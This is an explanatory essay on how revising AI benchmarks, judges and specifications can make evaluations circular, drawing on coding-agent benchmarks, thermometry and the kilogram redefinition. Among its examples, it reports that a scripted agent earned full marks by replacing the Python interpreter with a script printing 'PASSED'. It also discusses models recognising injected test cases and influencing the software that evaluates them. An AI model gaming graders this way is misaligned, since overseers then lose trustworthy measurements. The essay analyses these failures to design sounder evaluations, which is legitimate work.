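# Evaluating AI systems without circularity when judges, tests and specifications are revised

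## What makes an evaluation circular

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system tasks, records what it does, and ends in a verdict, usually a pass or a score. The evaluation's makers usually revise it by correcting wrong answer keys, replacing easy tasks with hard ones, and changing the software or model that does the grading. Such revisions can make the verdict more accurate. But the evaluation is circular if its makers would have revised it until the system succeeded, whatever the system had done, because the success then provides no evidence about the system.

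### The parts that need repair

One example is the evaluation of a coding agent, a language model joined to software that lets it open files and run commands. The agent receives a description of a bug in a real code repository and returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. Tests that the agent has never seen then run on the patched code, and another language model reads the patch and the test results and decides whether the patch is acceptable. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method) of roughly this design, which grades the same work with both unit tests and written rubrics.

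The specification states what counts as success. It includes the description of the bug, the behaviour the patch must produce, and the rubric. The instrument produces the record to be judged. It consists of the tasks, the hidden tests, and the harness, which is the software that presents each task to the agent and logs its output. The evaluator gives the verdict. Here it is a language model acting as an automated judge, while in simpler benchmarks it is a short program that counts passed tests. These parts overlap in practice. For example, a hidden test that requires behaviour nobody wrote down in effect adds a requirement to the specification.

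Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks of a widely used coding benchmark and repaired or removed 480 of them. In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. Two agent configurations followed the instruction and reported the name Sample.app, but the hidden test required Sample, because the original programmers' fix removes the .app ending, which the instruction didn't mention. Other faults helped the agents. In another task, the tests for a new cache covered only the error cases, so a function that always returned "false" passed.

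An item (one task with its tests or answer key) can also be sound but useless for ranking AI systems. On the repaired benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, with 95% intervals that overlap almost entirely. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this accuracy saturation, meaning that the accuracies of the best agents are statistically indistinguishable. The usual remedy is to revise the benchmark again by using harder items.

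A judge can also become less reliable because the outputs it assesses change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The training answers came from older models that solved between 17% and 26% of the problems at the first attempt. When the judges assessed answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%, every judge became less accurate under every training method. Training on the newer answers helped. The judges were fairly small, and a large general model might lose less accuracy, but the problem applies to any judge because its developers can only check it on outputs that already exist.

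### A working definition

Let x be a result that the system could produce, and let r(x) be the evaluation as its makers would revise it after seeing x. The function r is the revision rule, which can be a written procedure or just a habit. The rule is circular if the system passes r(x) for every possible x.

The simplest case needs only a little arithmetic. A system passes 60 of 100 items. The reviser looks at the 40 failures, finds each of them "unfair" and deletes it, and the score becomes 60/60, or 100%. Had the system passed 35 items the score would have been 35/35, and had it passed a single item, 1/1. In general k passes give k/k, which is 100% for any k of at least one. A very poor system, with a 5% chance on each item independently, passes at least one of the hundred with probability 1 − 0.95^100, about 99.4%. It therefore ends with a perfect score almost as surely as an excellent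 system does, and a reader who sees the perfect score has learned next to nothing about which of the two produced it. (By the letter of the definition one result escapes, since zero passes leave an empty test and 0/0 is not a score. A reviser who reruns the system until something passes closes that gap as well.)

Few people would openly adopt such a rule. A reviser is more likely to examine the failures one at a time, in good faith, and find something wrong with each, which is fairly easy when the items are long and the instructions loose. The definition covers both the open rule and the good-faith review, because it concerns what the reviser would have done after other results, which the final score does not show. Suppose instead that a reviewer audits all 100 items without knowing which ones the system passed, and removes 10 as faulty. If the system had passed 4 of those and failed 6, its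 score moves from 60% to 56/90, about 62%. Had the system passed only 30 items, the same audit would have removed the same 10 and left a score near 30%. Both revisers deleted items after the system had been scored, but only the audit kept the score dependent on what the system could do.

An evaluation can change after the fact without becoming circular, but only if someone has named beforehand a possible result that would still count as a failure. Neither the system being evaluated nor whoever revises the evaluation can be the one who decides whether that result occurs.

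An evaluation can be circular when the system being tested can control the grading. Dan and colleagues found that the original harness of their benchmark ran the grading program in the same sandbox the agent had just used. A scripted agent got full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". It was possible to fail the benchmark, but an agent could avoid failing without doing the task. The revised harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and grades it there. Someone revising an evaluation has the same kind of control if their own opinion is all that determines whether a failure counts.

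The same revision shows how much change the condition allows. Dan and colleagues edited well over a hundred instructions, but they never rewrote a hidden test to agree with an instruction, and they discarded tasks whose tests were faulty. The tests were the fixed reference, meaning the part that a given revision may not change. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then had to solve the task from the edited instruction alone, and the edit was released only if that solution passed. Sixteen repaired tasks were dropped before release. On the finished set, an empty patch fails every task, Opus 5 still fails four, and the weakest system in the comparison fails about one in eight. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established* (2026) similarly argues that the terms of an evaluation should carry version numbers and remain open to change, but that this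 openness must not be used "to tailor standards to results after the fact".

Circularity comes in degrees. Suppose a test has 100 items and a pass mark of 80%, and the reviser may delete up to d items that the system failed. A system that passes k items can then reach the mark whenever k ≥ 0.8 × (100 − d). It needs 80 passes with no deletions, 72 with 10, 48 with 40, and only one with 99. A system with 60 passes can reach the mark once 25 deletions are allowed. The more deletions are allowed, the fewer results count as failure, but no particular number of deletions separates honest revision from circular revision.

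Real revisions are often partly circular. CORE-Bench measures whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78%, and 95% after the benchmark's maintainers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that no one could reproduce any more. The maintainers had looked for errors that made the agent's score too low, and they themselves decided which answers were right. That is uncomfortably close to the reviser with the 40 deletions. However, the agent still failed two tasks after the regrading, and the maintainers had long before set aside a private test set of different papers, to be opened once an agent passed 80%. Regrading the old tasks could not affect how an agent would do on that set.

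In a later audit, Nadgir and colleagues also inspected tasks that agents had passed. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the repository. An audit that includes passed tasks can lower a score as well as raise it. On the corrected benchmark, the agents' scores ranged from 51.3% to 100%.

### Leakage, Goodhart's law and "The Evaluation Trap"

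A better-known problem, the leakage of test data into training, can also produce high scores that mean little. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that leakage is common, including an audit in which GPT-4 correctly filled in masked answer options from a popular multiple-choice benchmark 57% of the time. Leakage changes the system but not the test, so a system that did not memorise the items can still fail them, and fresh items expose one that did. Fresh items don't help under a circular revision rule, because the reviser will delete the failures among those too.

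Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for the measure. For example, a developer might tune an agent to satisfy hidden tests until it writes code that passes them but that no maintainer would accept. This again requires a system that changes under pressure, and it can happen even if nobody has revised the benchmark since its release. The 60-of-100 case involves no optimisation and can occur with a frozen model in a single run.

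Choosing tasks by their results can also guarantee failure. The working definition covers only guaranteed success, but guaranteed failure is just as uninformative. Wohnig and colleagues describe two models of equal ability, each able to solve half of a large pool of tasks. If a test contains only tasks that model A solves and model B does not, A will score 100% and B will score zero. They say the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, did something similar when they kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer. The 51-task "Hard" portion of SWE-Bench Pro V2 has a milder version of this problem. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, so low scores there partly reflect how the tasks were chosen.

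"Circularity" also has a wider sense. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that benchmarks help define the capability they are supposed to measure. In his account, researchers choose a measurable stand-in for a capability and then treat success on the stand-in as possession of the capability. Builders design systems that succeed on it, and after some years the field's idea of the capability has shrunk to what the benchmark can measure. He explicitly distinguishes this process from leakage and from Goodhart's law, which assumes that the measure drifts away from a stable target, whereas he argues that the target changes.

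Kalaitzidis's worked example is a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines capable of "autonomous learning", meaning learning from interaction with the world without humans managing the training. They would count the trials a machine needs to learn a new task and the hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's command of language, then compare both with human figures. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match those figures through ordinary statistical training, without the real-time correction by feedback that "autonomous learning" implies. He would interrupt the feedback and see whether learning suffers.

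An evaluation can be circular in either sense without being circular in the other. A benchmark that nobody has ever revised, and that most systems fail, can still be circular in Kalaitzidis's sense. Deleting 40 inconvenient items is circular under the working definition, even if it doesn't change what anyone means by coding ability. Records and a little arithmetic can often show whether a particular revision rule could ever have produced a failure. The historical claim that a field has quietly redefined reasoning or learning to suit its tests is much harder to check. Kalaitzidis says his method should be abandoned if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as criteria derived from mechanisms. He offers one conceptual audit and no measurements, so whether they do remains open.

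His objection is probably weakest where the claim is only about behaviour. The owner of a repository, for example, wants a patch that works and may not care what mechanism produced it. But the objection does point to a gap in the working definition, because an evaluation can have a good failure condition that is outside everyone's control and still test the wrong thing.

### Why a bad result does not show what is at fault

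A failure can have causes other than the agent's ability, so accepting every failure as it stands is not a sound way to avoid the risks of revision. To predict that a competent agent will pass a task, we have to assume that the agent can do the work, that the instrument records it faithfully, that the specification describes success correctly, and that the evaluator applies the specification. If the agent fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

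Philosophers of science know this as the Duhem problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* names *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, as its classic source. The standard example is Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Either the theory was wrong or one of the assumptions behind the calculation was. Adams and Le Verrier rejected the assumption about the number of planets and calculated where another one would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the predicted place. Their revision saved the theory from a bad result, as a circular revision does for a system. But it also made a prediction that could have failed, and neither man had any control over whether a planet was there.

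When an AI agent fails, it is often hard to tell whether the model or the harness is responsible. Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the maintainers' own harness and, about a week later, 78% on the same tasks with a new one, so the 42% was not the model's limit. But the old harness was not worse for every model, since the slightly older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with it than with the new one. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, changing either the harness or the model while holding the other fixed. The ranking of the harnesses varied with the model and the benchmark. Some failures therefore result from the combination of model and harness, and should not be attributed to either alone.

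The specification can also be at fault. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, a 2026 study of business agents, experts in the business classify each flagged failure as a real defect, a harmless alternative or an ambiguity in the specification.

A good result can also come from a faulty evaluation, but people are much less likely to look for the fault. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examined 4,320 runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers and a program checks the final state of a database. To find the correct final state, the program reset the database and ran the reference solution in it, but it never restored the agent's version. Chen's own harness scored each run afterwards, so in many cases it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Replaying the agents' recorded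 actions on a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. The benchmark's own software was unaffected because it reads the verdict before the overwritten database can matter, so the error arose only when the benchmark's program was combined with Chen's harness.

Evaluators investigate failures but leave most successes unexamined, so the errors they find are disproportionately ones that lowered the system's score. This imbalance partly explains how careful people end up with nearly circular rules. In the SWE-Bench Pro revision, a language model read the failed runs of four agent configurations and attributed each failure to the model or to the task. A judge that always blamed the task would have reproduced the 60-of-100 case. Engineers reviewed every flag from this audit and from a separate comparison of instructions with tests, and they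 rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks.

Experiments can narrow down the source of an error. In an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) does not accept judgment alone as grounds for declaring an error. If a language model flags a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent must write a patch that follows the instruction but differs from the original fix in the disputed detail, then run the tests on it. If the patch passes, the flag is rejected. If it fails, language models decide whether the patch was a reasonable reading of the instruction, because running the tests cannot settle that question.

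## How thermometers and the kilogram were revised

Settling a dispute by experiment requires an instrument that both sides already trust. Nineteenth-century physicists had no such instrument for temperature, because only a better thermometer could have checked their thermometers. Metrologists, the scientists who maintain units of measurement, had a similar difficulty when they replaced the metal cylinder that had defined the kilogram since 1889. In both cases, people revised an instrument while still depending on it, and they used checks that their revisions could have failed.

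### Thermometers with nothing to check them against

A liquid thermometer converts a length into a temperature. Its maker marks the level of the liquid in freezing water as 0 °C and in boiling water as 100 °C, then divides the tube between them into equal parts. This scale is accurate only if the liquid expands evenly with temperature, and different liquids can't all do so. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce a comparison of three thermometers whose makers set them to agree at 0 and 100 °C. When the mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, the alcohol one reads 44 °C and the water one reads 26 °C.

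In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning that the measurement relies on a law. We can't observe the temperature X directly, so we infer it from the height Y of the liquid, which we can observe, using a law X = f(Y). To test the law we would need pairs of values for X and Y, but we can only get X from a thermometer, and every thermometer already assumes such a law.

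Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem in the eighteenth century by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water, calculating the temperature of the mixture, and seeing which liquid's reading came closest to it. Mercury's did. However, his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and nobody could check that without a thermometer either.

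In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is correct, any two of that type must give the same reading in the same bath, since the bath has only one temperature. He therefore varied design features that should make no difference. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at 0 and 100 °C but differed by several degrees at high temperatures, because each kind of glass expands differently. Air thermometers filled at different densities still agreed closely. Regnault concluded that air was the better standard.

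His test could eliminate a type of thermometer but could not prove one correct. The NYU notes point out that Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly, and that he tested it only up to about 340 °C. Thermometers that were all stuck at 20 °C would also agree perfectly. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that one could always think of another feature to vary, so Regnault eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough to work with.

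Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, in an episode with him, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. People first accepted fluid-filled tubes as indicators of heat because the fluid rose when things felt hotter. They then used the tubes to correct their sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the fluid stands at the same height. They also used the tubes to identify freezing and boiling as nearly fixed points, which gave them numbered scales. With numbered thermometers, they measured how the boiling point changes with air pressure. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature by thermodynamic theory rather than by the behaviour of a particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from the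 theory's ideal gas, and physicists used such measurements to correct the gas thermometer.

Each new standard had to agree roughly with the old one before scientists would use it to correct the old one's details. Nobody would have accepted a thermometer that gave a higher reading in ice than in steam. This requirement keeps the process from being arbitrary, though it can't rule out an error that the old and new standards share.

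### The conditions for a new kilogram

Until 20 May 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder. No weighing could show that the prototype had become lighter, because if it lost material, everything else became heavier by definition. But its official copies drifted relative to it, and *The New Kilogram Definition and its Implications for High-Precision Mass Tolerance Classes* gives this drift as a reason for replacing the prototype. The new definition fixes the numerical value of the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency.

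*Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), from the CCM, the international committee responsible for mass measurement, describes two kinds of experiment that connect the Planck constant h to a weight. In a Kibble balance, a current I in a coil of wire length L in a magnetic field B holds up a mass m, so mg = BLI, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The operators then move the coil at speed v and measure the voltage it generates, U = BLv. Combining the two equations gives m = UI/(gv), which eliminates B and L, both hard to measure. The operators use quantum electrical standards to express U and I in terms of h. The other method uses a nearly perfect sphere of pure silicon. The experimenters work out the number of atoms from the sphere's volume and the spacing of its crystal lattice, then multiply by the mass of one atom, which they calculate from h. The two methods have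 little in common, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

Until 2019, laboratories used these experiments to measure h from a known mass, but they now use them to measure mass from the fixed value of h. Any error in the old measurements of h would carry over into the new kilogram, so the committee set conditions for fixing the value. CCM (2013) required at least three independent experiments, using both methods, to give consistent values of h with relative uncertainties of at most 5 parts in 10⁸. At least one had to reach 2 parts in 10⁸. For a one-kilogram weight, these limits are 50 and 20 micrograms. The laboratories also had to compare their weights with the old prototype as directly as possible and test the procedures for passing the new unit on to users.

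By 2017 the laboratories had easily met the limits on uncertainty. *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants* (Wood and Pachucki, 2017) lists uncertainties of about 9 parts per billion for the Canadian Kibble balance, 13 for the American one at NIST, and 12 for the newest silicon sphere. But the results did not agree. The silicon result was about 29 parts per billion above the value about to be recommended by CODATA, the body that recommends values for physical constants. The NIST result, which *Measurement of the Planck constant* (2017) gives as 6.626069934 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, was about 33 parts per billion below that value, or roughly 2.4 times its stated uncertainty.

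A chi-squared test can show whether such disagreement is too large to be due to chance. It divides each result's distance from the weighted mean by the stated uncertainty, then adds up the squares of these ratios. According to CCM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017), the results as a whole failed at the 2.2% level, and the Canadian, American and silicon results taken alone failed at 0.15%.

Any set of results will pass this test if the uncertainties are large enough, since multiplying them all by c divides the total by c². Laboratories could therefore always meet a requirement of agreement by enlarging their uncertainties, so the requirement needs the upper limits as well. Lars Nielsen, who reviewed the conditions for the committee, calculated that the three experiments would become consistent if their uncertainties grew by a factor of 2.55. But the best of them would then have an uncertainty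 of 23 parts per billion, which is over the limit of 20. CODATA applied a smaller factor to all the data, which raised the uncertainty of its recommended value from 6 to 10 parts per billion. The same factor would have raised the Canadian result's uncertainty to about 15, inside the limit. Whether the experiments met the conditions thus depended on a statistical choice that the 2013 text had left open.

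Nielsen told the meeting that the conditions on agreement and uncertainty were "not strictly fulfilled" without such an adjustment, but that the experiments had met them "in spirit". PTB, the German national institute, held that the experiments had not met the conditions. Its representative Frank Härtig pointed out that changes in the recommended h since 1998 amounted to 200 µg on the kilogram, and proposed waiting four years. Possolo, Schlamminger and colleagues (2018) later argued in *Evaluation of the accuracy, consistency, and stability of measurements* that the recommended values showed no statistically significant trend. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since Possolo and Schlamminger worked at NIST and the discrepant silicon sphere came from PTB's new crystal.

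The committee went ahead, loosening its requirement of agreement in stages. CCM (2010) had required agreement "at the 95 % level of confidence". The 2013 conditions said only "consistent", without naming a test. CCM (2017) declared the conditions met and restated them without the word "consistent", although it also records that the most recent results failed the chi-squared test. The committee therefore relaxed a condition after seeing results that didn't meet it. The exercise wasn't entirely circular, because experiments with uncertainties above the limits would still have failed, but the requirement of agreement no longer affected the outcome.

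The committee asked the laboratories not to issue calibrations from their own disputed results. Until their experiments agreed within their uncertainties, they were to use a shared average called the consensus value. Customers would then no longer receive calibrations based on different values of the kilogram because the laboratories disagreed.

### Keeping the old unit while testing the new one

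The new kilogram could match the old one only if experimenters knew what the old unit was. In 2014, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) compared its working unit with the prototype and found that the working unit had become 35 µg too large, as *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (2015) reports. The experimenters had used weights calibrated in that unit, so they had to correct their values of the Planck constant, h. *Model uncertainty and reference value of the Planck constant* (2016) also describes this correction. Without the comparison, the experimenters would have built the error into the new definition.

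CODATA then chose h = 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, with enough digits to keep the prototype at one kilogram on the day of the change. This made h exact and moved the uncertainty to the prototype, which people could now find to be heavier or lighter than one kilogram.

The BIPM has since compared the experiments three times. Each laboratory determines the mass of its own weights from h and sends them to the BIPM, which compares them with working standards that it had earlier compared with the prototype. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round, in which ten institutes took part. The chi-squared total was 5.5, well under the consistency cut-off of 16.9. The Canadian result, 20.2 µg above the mean with an uncertainty of 11.8 µg, contributed more than half of that total: (20.2/11.8)², or about 2.9. The BIPM's *Third Consensus Value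 of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) gives the total adjustment since the redefinition as 12 µg, which is within the consensus value's uncertainty of 20 µg. The much larger instability that Härtig feared has not appeared so far.

China's institute sent two weights to this comparison, and its results for them differed by 195 µg relative to the BIPM's. Neither side found a cause, and the institute agreed to withdraw the weight that disagreed with the other laboratories' results. If that weight alone had represented China, it would have added more than 20 to the chi-squared total, and the results would have failed the test. The organisers had a reason to suspect the weight rather than the method, since the same balance gave a normal result for the other weight. Still, agreement with the other laboratories influenced which of the two they kept. Stock and colleagues published the rejected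 value, so readers can check the chi-squared calculation.

Laboratories can also agree without being right if they know what results to expect. At the 2017 meeting, Andrea Peruzzi asked why the results of an earlier trial comparison had agreed so well. Nielsen answered that the participants in effect already knew what the results would be. Alan Steele of the Canadian institute disagreed, citing the rigour of the institute's work. The minutes don't show who was right, but the question would have been unnecessary if the laboratories had measured without access to each other's values.

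### The experimenters' regress

Weights and thermometers can be checked against an older standard. The sociologist Harry Collins asked what happens when an experiment has no such standard because it looks for something nobody has detected before. We judge a detector by whether it gives the correct result, but we need a good detector to know what the correct result is. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. It is related to the Duhem problem but specifically concerns the competence of the experiment. Collins concluded that scientists end such disputes partly by social means, such as reputation and persuasion.

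Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. Whether their detectors or Weber's were faulty depended on whether strong gravitational waves existed. Collins argued that no experimental test could show which detectors were faulty without assuming an answer to that question.

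Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that the critics had evidence about the detectors that did not depend on whether the waves existed. The critics fed electrical pulses of known strength into the bars and checked whether the detector and its analysis picked them up. Their method of analysis found these pulses much better than Weber's did. When Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape, the critics also analysed their own data by his method and still found nothing. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another group's, but the clocks on the two recordings turned out to be about four hours apart. An analysis that finds simultaneous signals in recordings made hours apart is faulty whether or not gravitational waves exist.

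Franklin's reply refutes the claim that scientists have no independent way to assess a detector. It is weaker when it relies on calibration alone, as Collins argued in return. An injected pulse shows that the detector responds to that kind of pulse, but scientists must still judge whether the unknown signal would be similar enough. The critics' case was strong because several different checks supported the same conclusion, and Weber would have had to explain away each one separately.

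The physicists who later built the LIGO detectors extended the method to the people analysing the data. In September 2010, five years before the upgraded detectors recorded a real gravitational wave, a small team secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate one. The rest of the collaboration found the signal, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was artificial. Injecting a fake signal this way tests the instrument, the software and the analysts' judgement together.

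### What carries over to tests of AI systems

Regnault's test is easy to apply to an automated judge. An evaluator can give the judge the same two answers in the opposite order, or the same answer with different formatting, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the judge is unreliable on that item, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing the right verdict. But consistency doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that passes everything is perfectly consistent, like the thermometers stuck at 20 °C.

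Evaluators can expose that judge with injected signals. They add deliberately faulty patches, and correct patches in an unusual style, to the ordinary submissions. Suppose a judge accepts 18 of 20 correct patches and 9 of 20 faulty ones. Its accuracy on the real submissions is still unknown, but it misses many faults of the planted kind. Weber's objection also applies here, because the faults people think of planting may differ from those that agents produce. Evaluators can reduce this difference by taking some of the planted cases from real failures.

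Agreement between methods counts for more when the methods differ, as the kilogram's revision shows. Running hidden tests and having an engineer read the code are likely to miss different faults. Two language models trained on much the same text may miss the same ones, so their agreement is more like that of two Kibble balances with the same faulty part. The kilogram's revision also shows that conditions set in advance must specify the statistical test and how people will handle outliers. If the condition is only that two judges be "consistent", people can decide afterwards what that means. Evaluators should run the old and new instruments side by side before retiring the old one, as the BIPM did with the prototype.

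The analogy partly fails because the physical cases assume a single true value. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because one bath can't have two temperatures. But an agent can score differently under two harnesses even if neither is faulty. Two tests of "coding ability" may likewise disagree because they measure different things, and forcing them to agree would then lose information.

The more serious difference is that AI models can adapt to the way they are measured, while temperature and silicon atoms cannot. Developers can train a model on outputs that a judge accepts, and the model may learn the judge's errors along with its standards. A model may also recognise an injected case and behave differently on it, so evaluators need to keep making new ones that look like ordinary cases. LIGO only had to keep its injection secret from the analysts, but AI evaluators must also hide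 theirs from the model being tested.

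## Choosing what a revision may not change

A fixed reference is of little use if the system under evaluation helped to produce it. Published scores rarely show whether it did, so anyone revising an evaluation should first list everything the score depends on. The list includes the task descriptions, the answer keys or tests, the harness, the judge, the reports that prompt revisions, and the people who set the pass mark. They should note beside each entry whether the evaluated system, a related model or the developer influenced it. They can then choose which parts to hold fixed while they revise the others.

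What counts as "related" depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Koch (2026) points out in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that a language model trained by an outside program doesn't modify itself, but the model and the training program taken together do. Similarly, a judge from the same developer is outside the system if we are evaluating a single model, but part of it if we are evaluating the developer's whole model family. The wider boundary is safer for a dependency list, because models that share training data or learned from each other's outputs can make the same mistakes.

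### A worked list for a coding agent

Suppose a company tests a coding agent built on its largest model, using 100 bug descriptions that its engineers collected from real repositories. A smaller model from the same family wrote the hidden tests. The agent's own model reads each failed run and writes an error report, which blames either the agent or the task. A third model from the family judges the patches. The list might look like this:

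| The score depends on | Who supplies it | How the model family could affect the score | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug descriptions | Engineers | The models may have seen the bugs in training | Use bugs reported after training ended |
| Hidden tests | A smaller model of the family | The tests may contain the agent's own misreading of the description | Have engineers write them before seeing any patch |
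| Harness | Engineers, with the agent's help | A bug that favours the agent may stay in | Run an empty patch and some known good patches through it |
| Error reports | The agent's own model | Faults that helped the agent never come up | Have outsiders review passes as well as failures |
| Judge | A third model of the family | It may share the agent's mistakes or prefer the family's style | Check it against human labels, and don't let it overrule a failed test |
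| Pass mark | The company | The company can pick it after seeing the score | Fix it beforehand |

Now suppose the family's models misread eight of the descriptions in the same way. One description asks for the files changed since Monday, and the models leave out files changed on Monday itself, which the users wanted included. The agent's patch passes because the tests are based on the same misreading, and the judge approves it. Nothing fails, so nobody writes an error report. The agent is right on 70 of the 100 tasks but scores 78. A rival agent from another family is right on 74, including those eight, but scores 66, so the less accurate agent wins by 12 points.

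A judge from another family would probably not fix this, since it would see patches that pass every test. Better error reports wouldn't fix it either if they cover only the agent's failures. The company should first make the tests independent of the model family. If engineers write the tests and read the eight descriptions correctly, the scores become 70 and 74. But a failed test must then be final, or at least be reviewed by a person. Otherwise a judge from the family could restore the eight passes by declaring the tests unfair.

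The company can use its models in parts of the evaluation if each route from the models to the verdict includes a check that the models don't control and that can turn a pass into a failure. For example, the models could draft the tests if an engineer who hasn't seen the patches must approve each test. This is weaker than having the engineer write the tests from the description, because someone who reads a draft first may adopt its interpretation.

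### Evaluations that the evaluated models helped to make

Anthropic discloses a dependency of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the document that reports the model's test results. Its staff used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the software that measures it. It considers the risk insignificant in this case because it believes its usual training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.

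The lack of evidence for such goals is less reassuring than it sounds, since some of the tests that could have found them presumably ran on software the model had helped debug. A model can also bias its own evaluation without having bad goals. If engineers mostly ask it why a run failed, it will mostly fix faults that lowered its score. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* argues that Anthropic acknowledges this circularity without resolving it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* goes further, claiming that most of the card is Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision. That is probably too strong, since Anthropic also relied on outside testers, trials with human participants and a staff survey.

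Surveying a developer's own employees makes the evaluation depend on the developer. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model's benchmark scores were too high to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do it with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tooling. These employees know the work better than outsiders, but they were judging their own employer's product and knew which model it was. Anthropic had already promised to write the risk report that a positive answer would require, partly to avoid depending on such judgements.

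In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index draws on internal work records, including Slack messages, and uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Anthropic's own models rated the records, the index carries that risk too.

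The low February figure is some evidence that the rater was not generally over-generous. If the rater had wrongly put 5% of February's work at AL4, the figure would have been at least 5%. But this reasoning assumes the same rater and instructions in both months, and it is weaker for August. By then more than 90% of the work was at AL3 (the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction) or above. Many more records were therefore near the line between AL3 and AL4, and the rater had to judge from messages and documents how close the direction had been. Outsiders could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing Anthropic's ratings. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics, which would allow such a check.

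Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *MOSAIC-Bench*, looked for an advantage to models that had helped to build a benchmark. Their benchmark tests whether coding agents write exploitable code when a series of ordinary-looking requests adds up to a security flaw. Four models helped to construct the tasks, and three of them are among the nine agents tested. These three builders produced exploitable code in 60.1% of cases on average, compared with 69.9% for the other six agents. Since exploitable code is a bad result, the builders have the better safety record by almost ten percentage points, although Steinberg and Gal write that the builders trail the others and claim only "no detectable advantage at this sample size".

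Chance could explain this gap, but only four of the 84 ways to choose three agents out of nine give an average as low as the builders'. The builders are also strong models. Three of the other six agents are their siblings (GPT 5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each builder is newer or larger than its sibling and did 5 to 24 points better. If familiarity with how a model family constructs tasks had helped, the siblings should have benefited somewhat too. Yet they averaged 71.7%, slightly worse than the 68.1% of the three agents from other companies. The builders may simply be more careful programmers. If records show which model proposed each task, Steinberg and Gal could compare each builder's results on its own tasks with its results on the other builders' tasks.

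### Do errors in an answer key affect all models equally?

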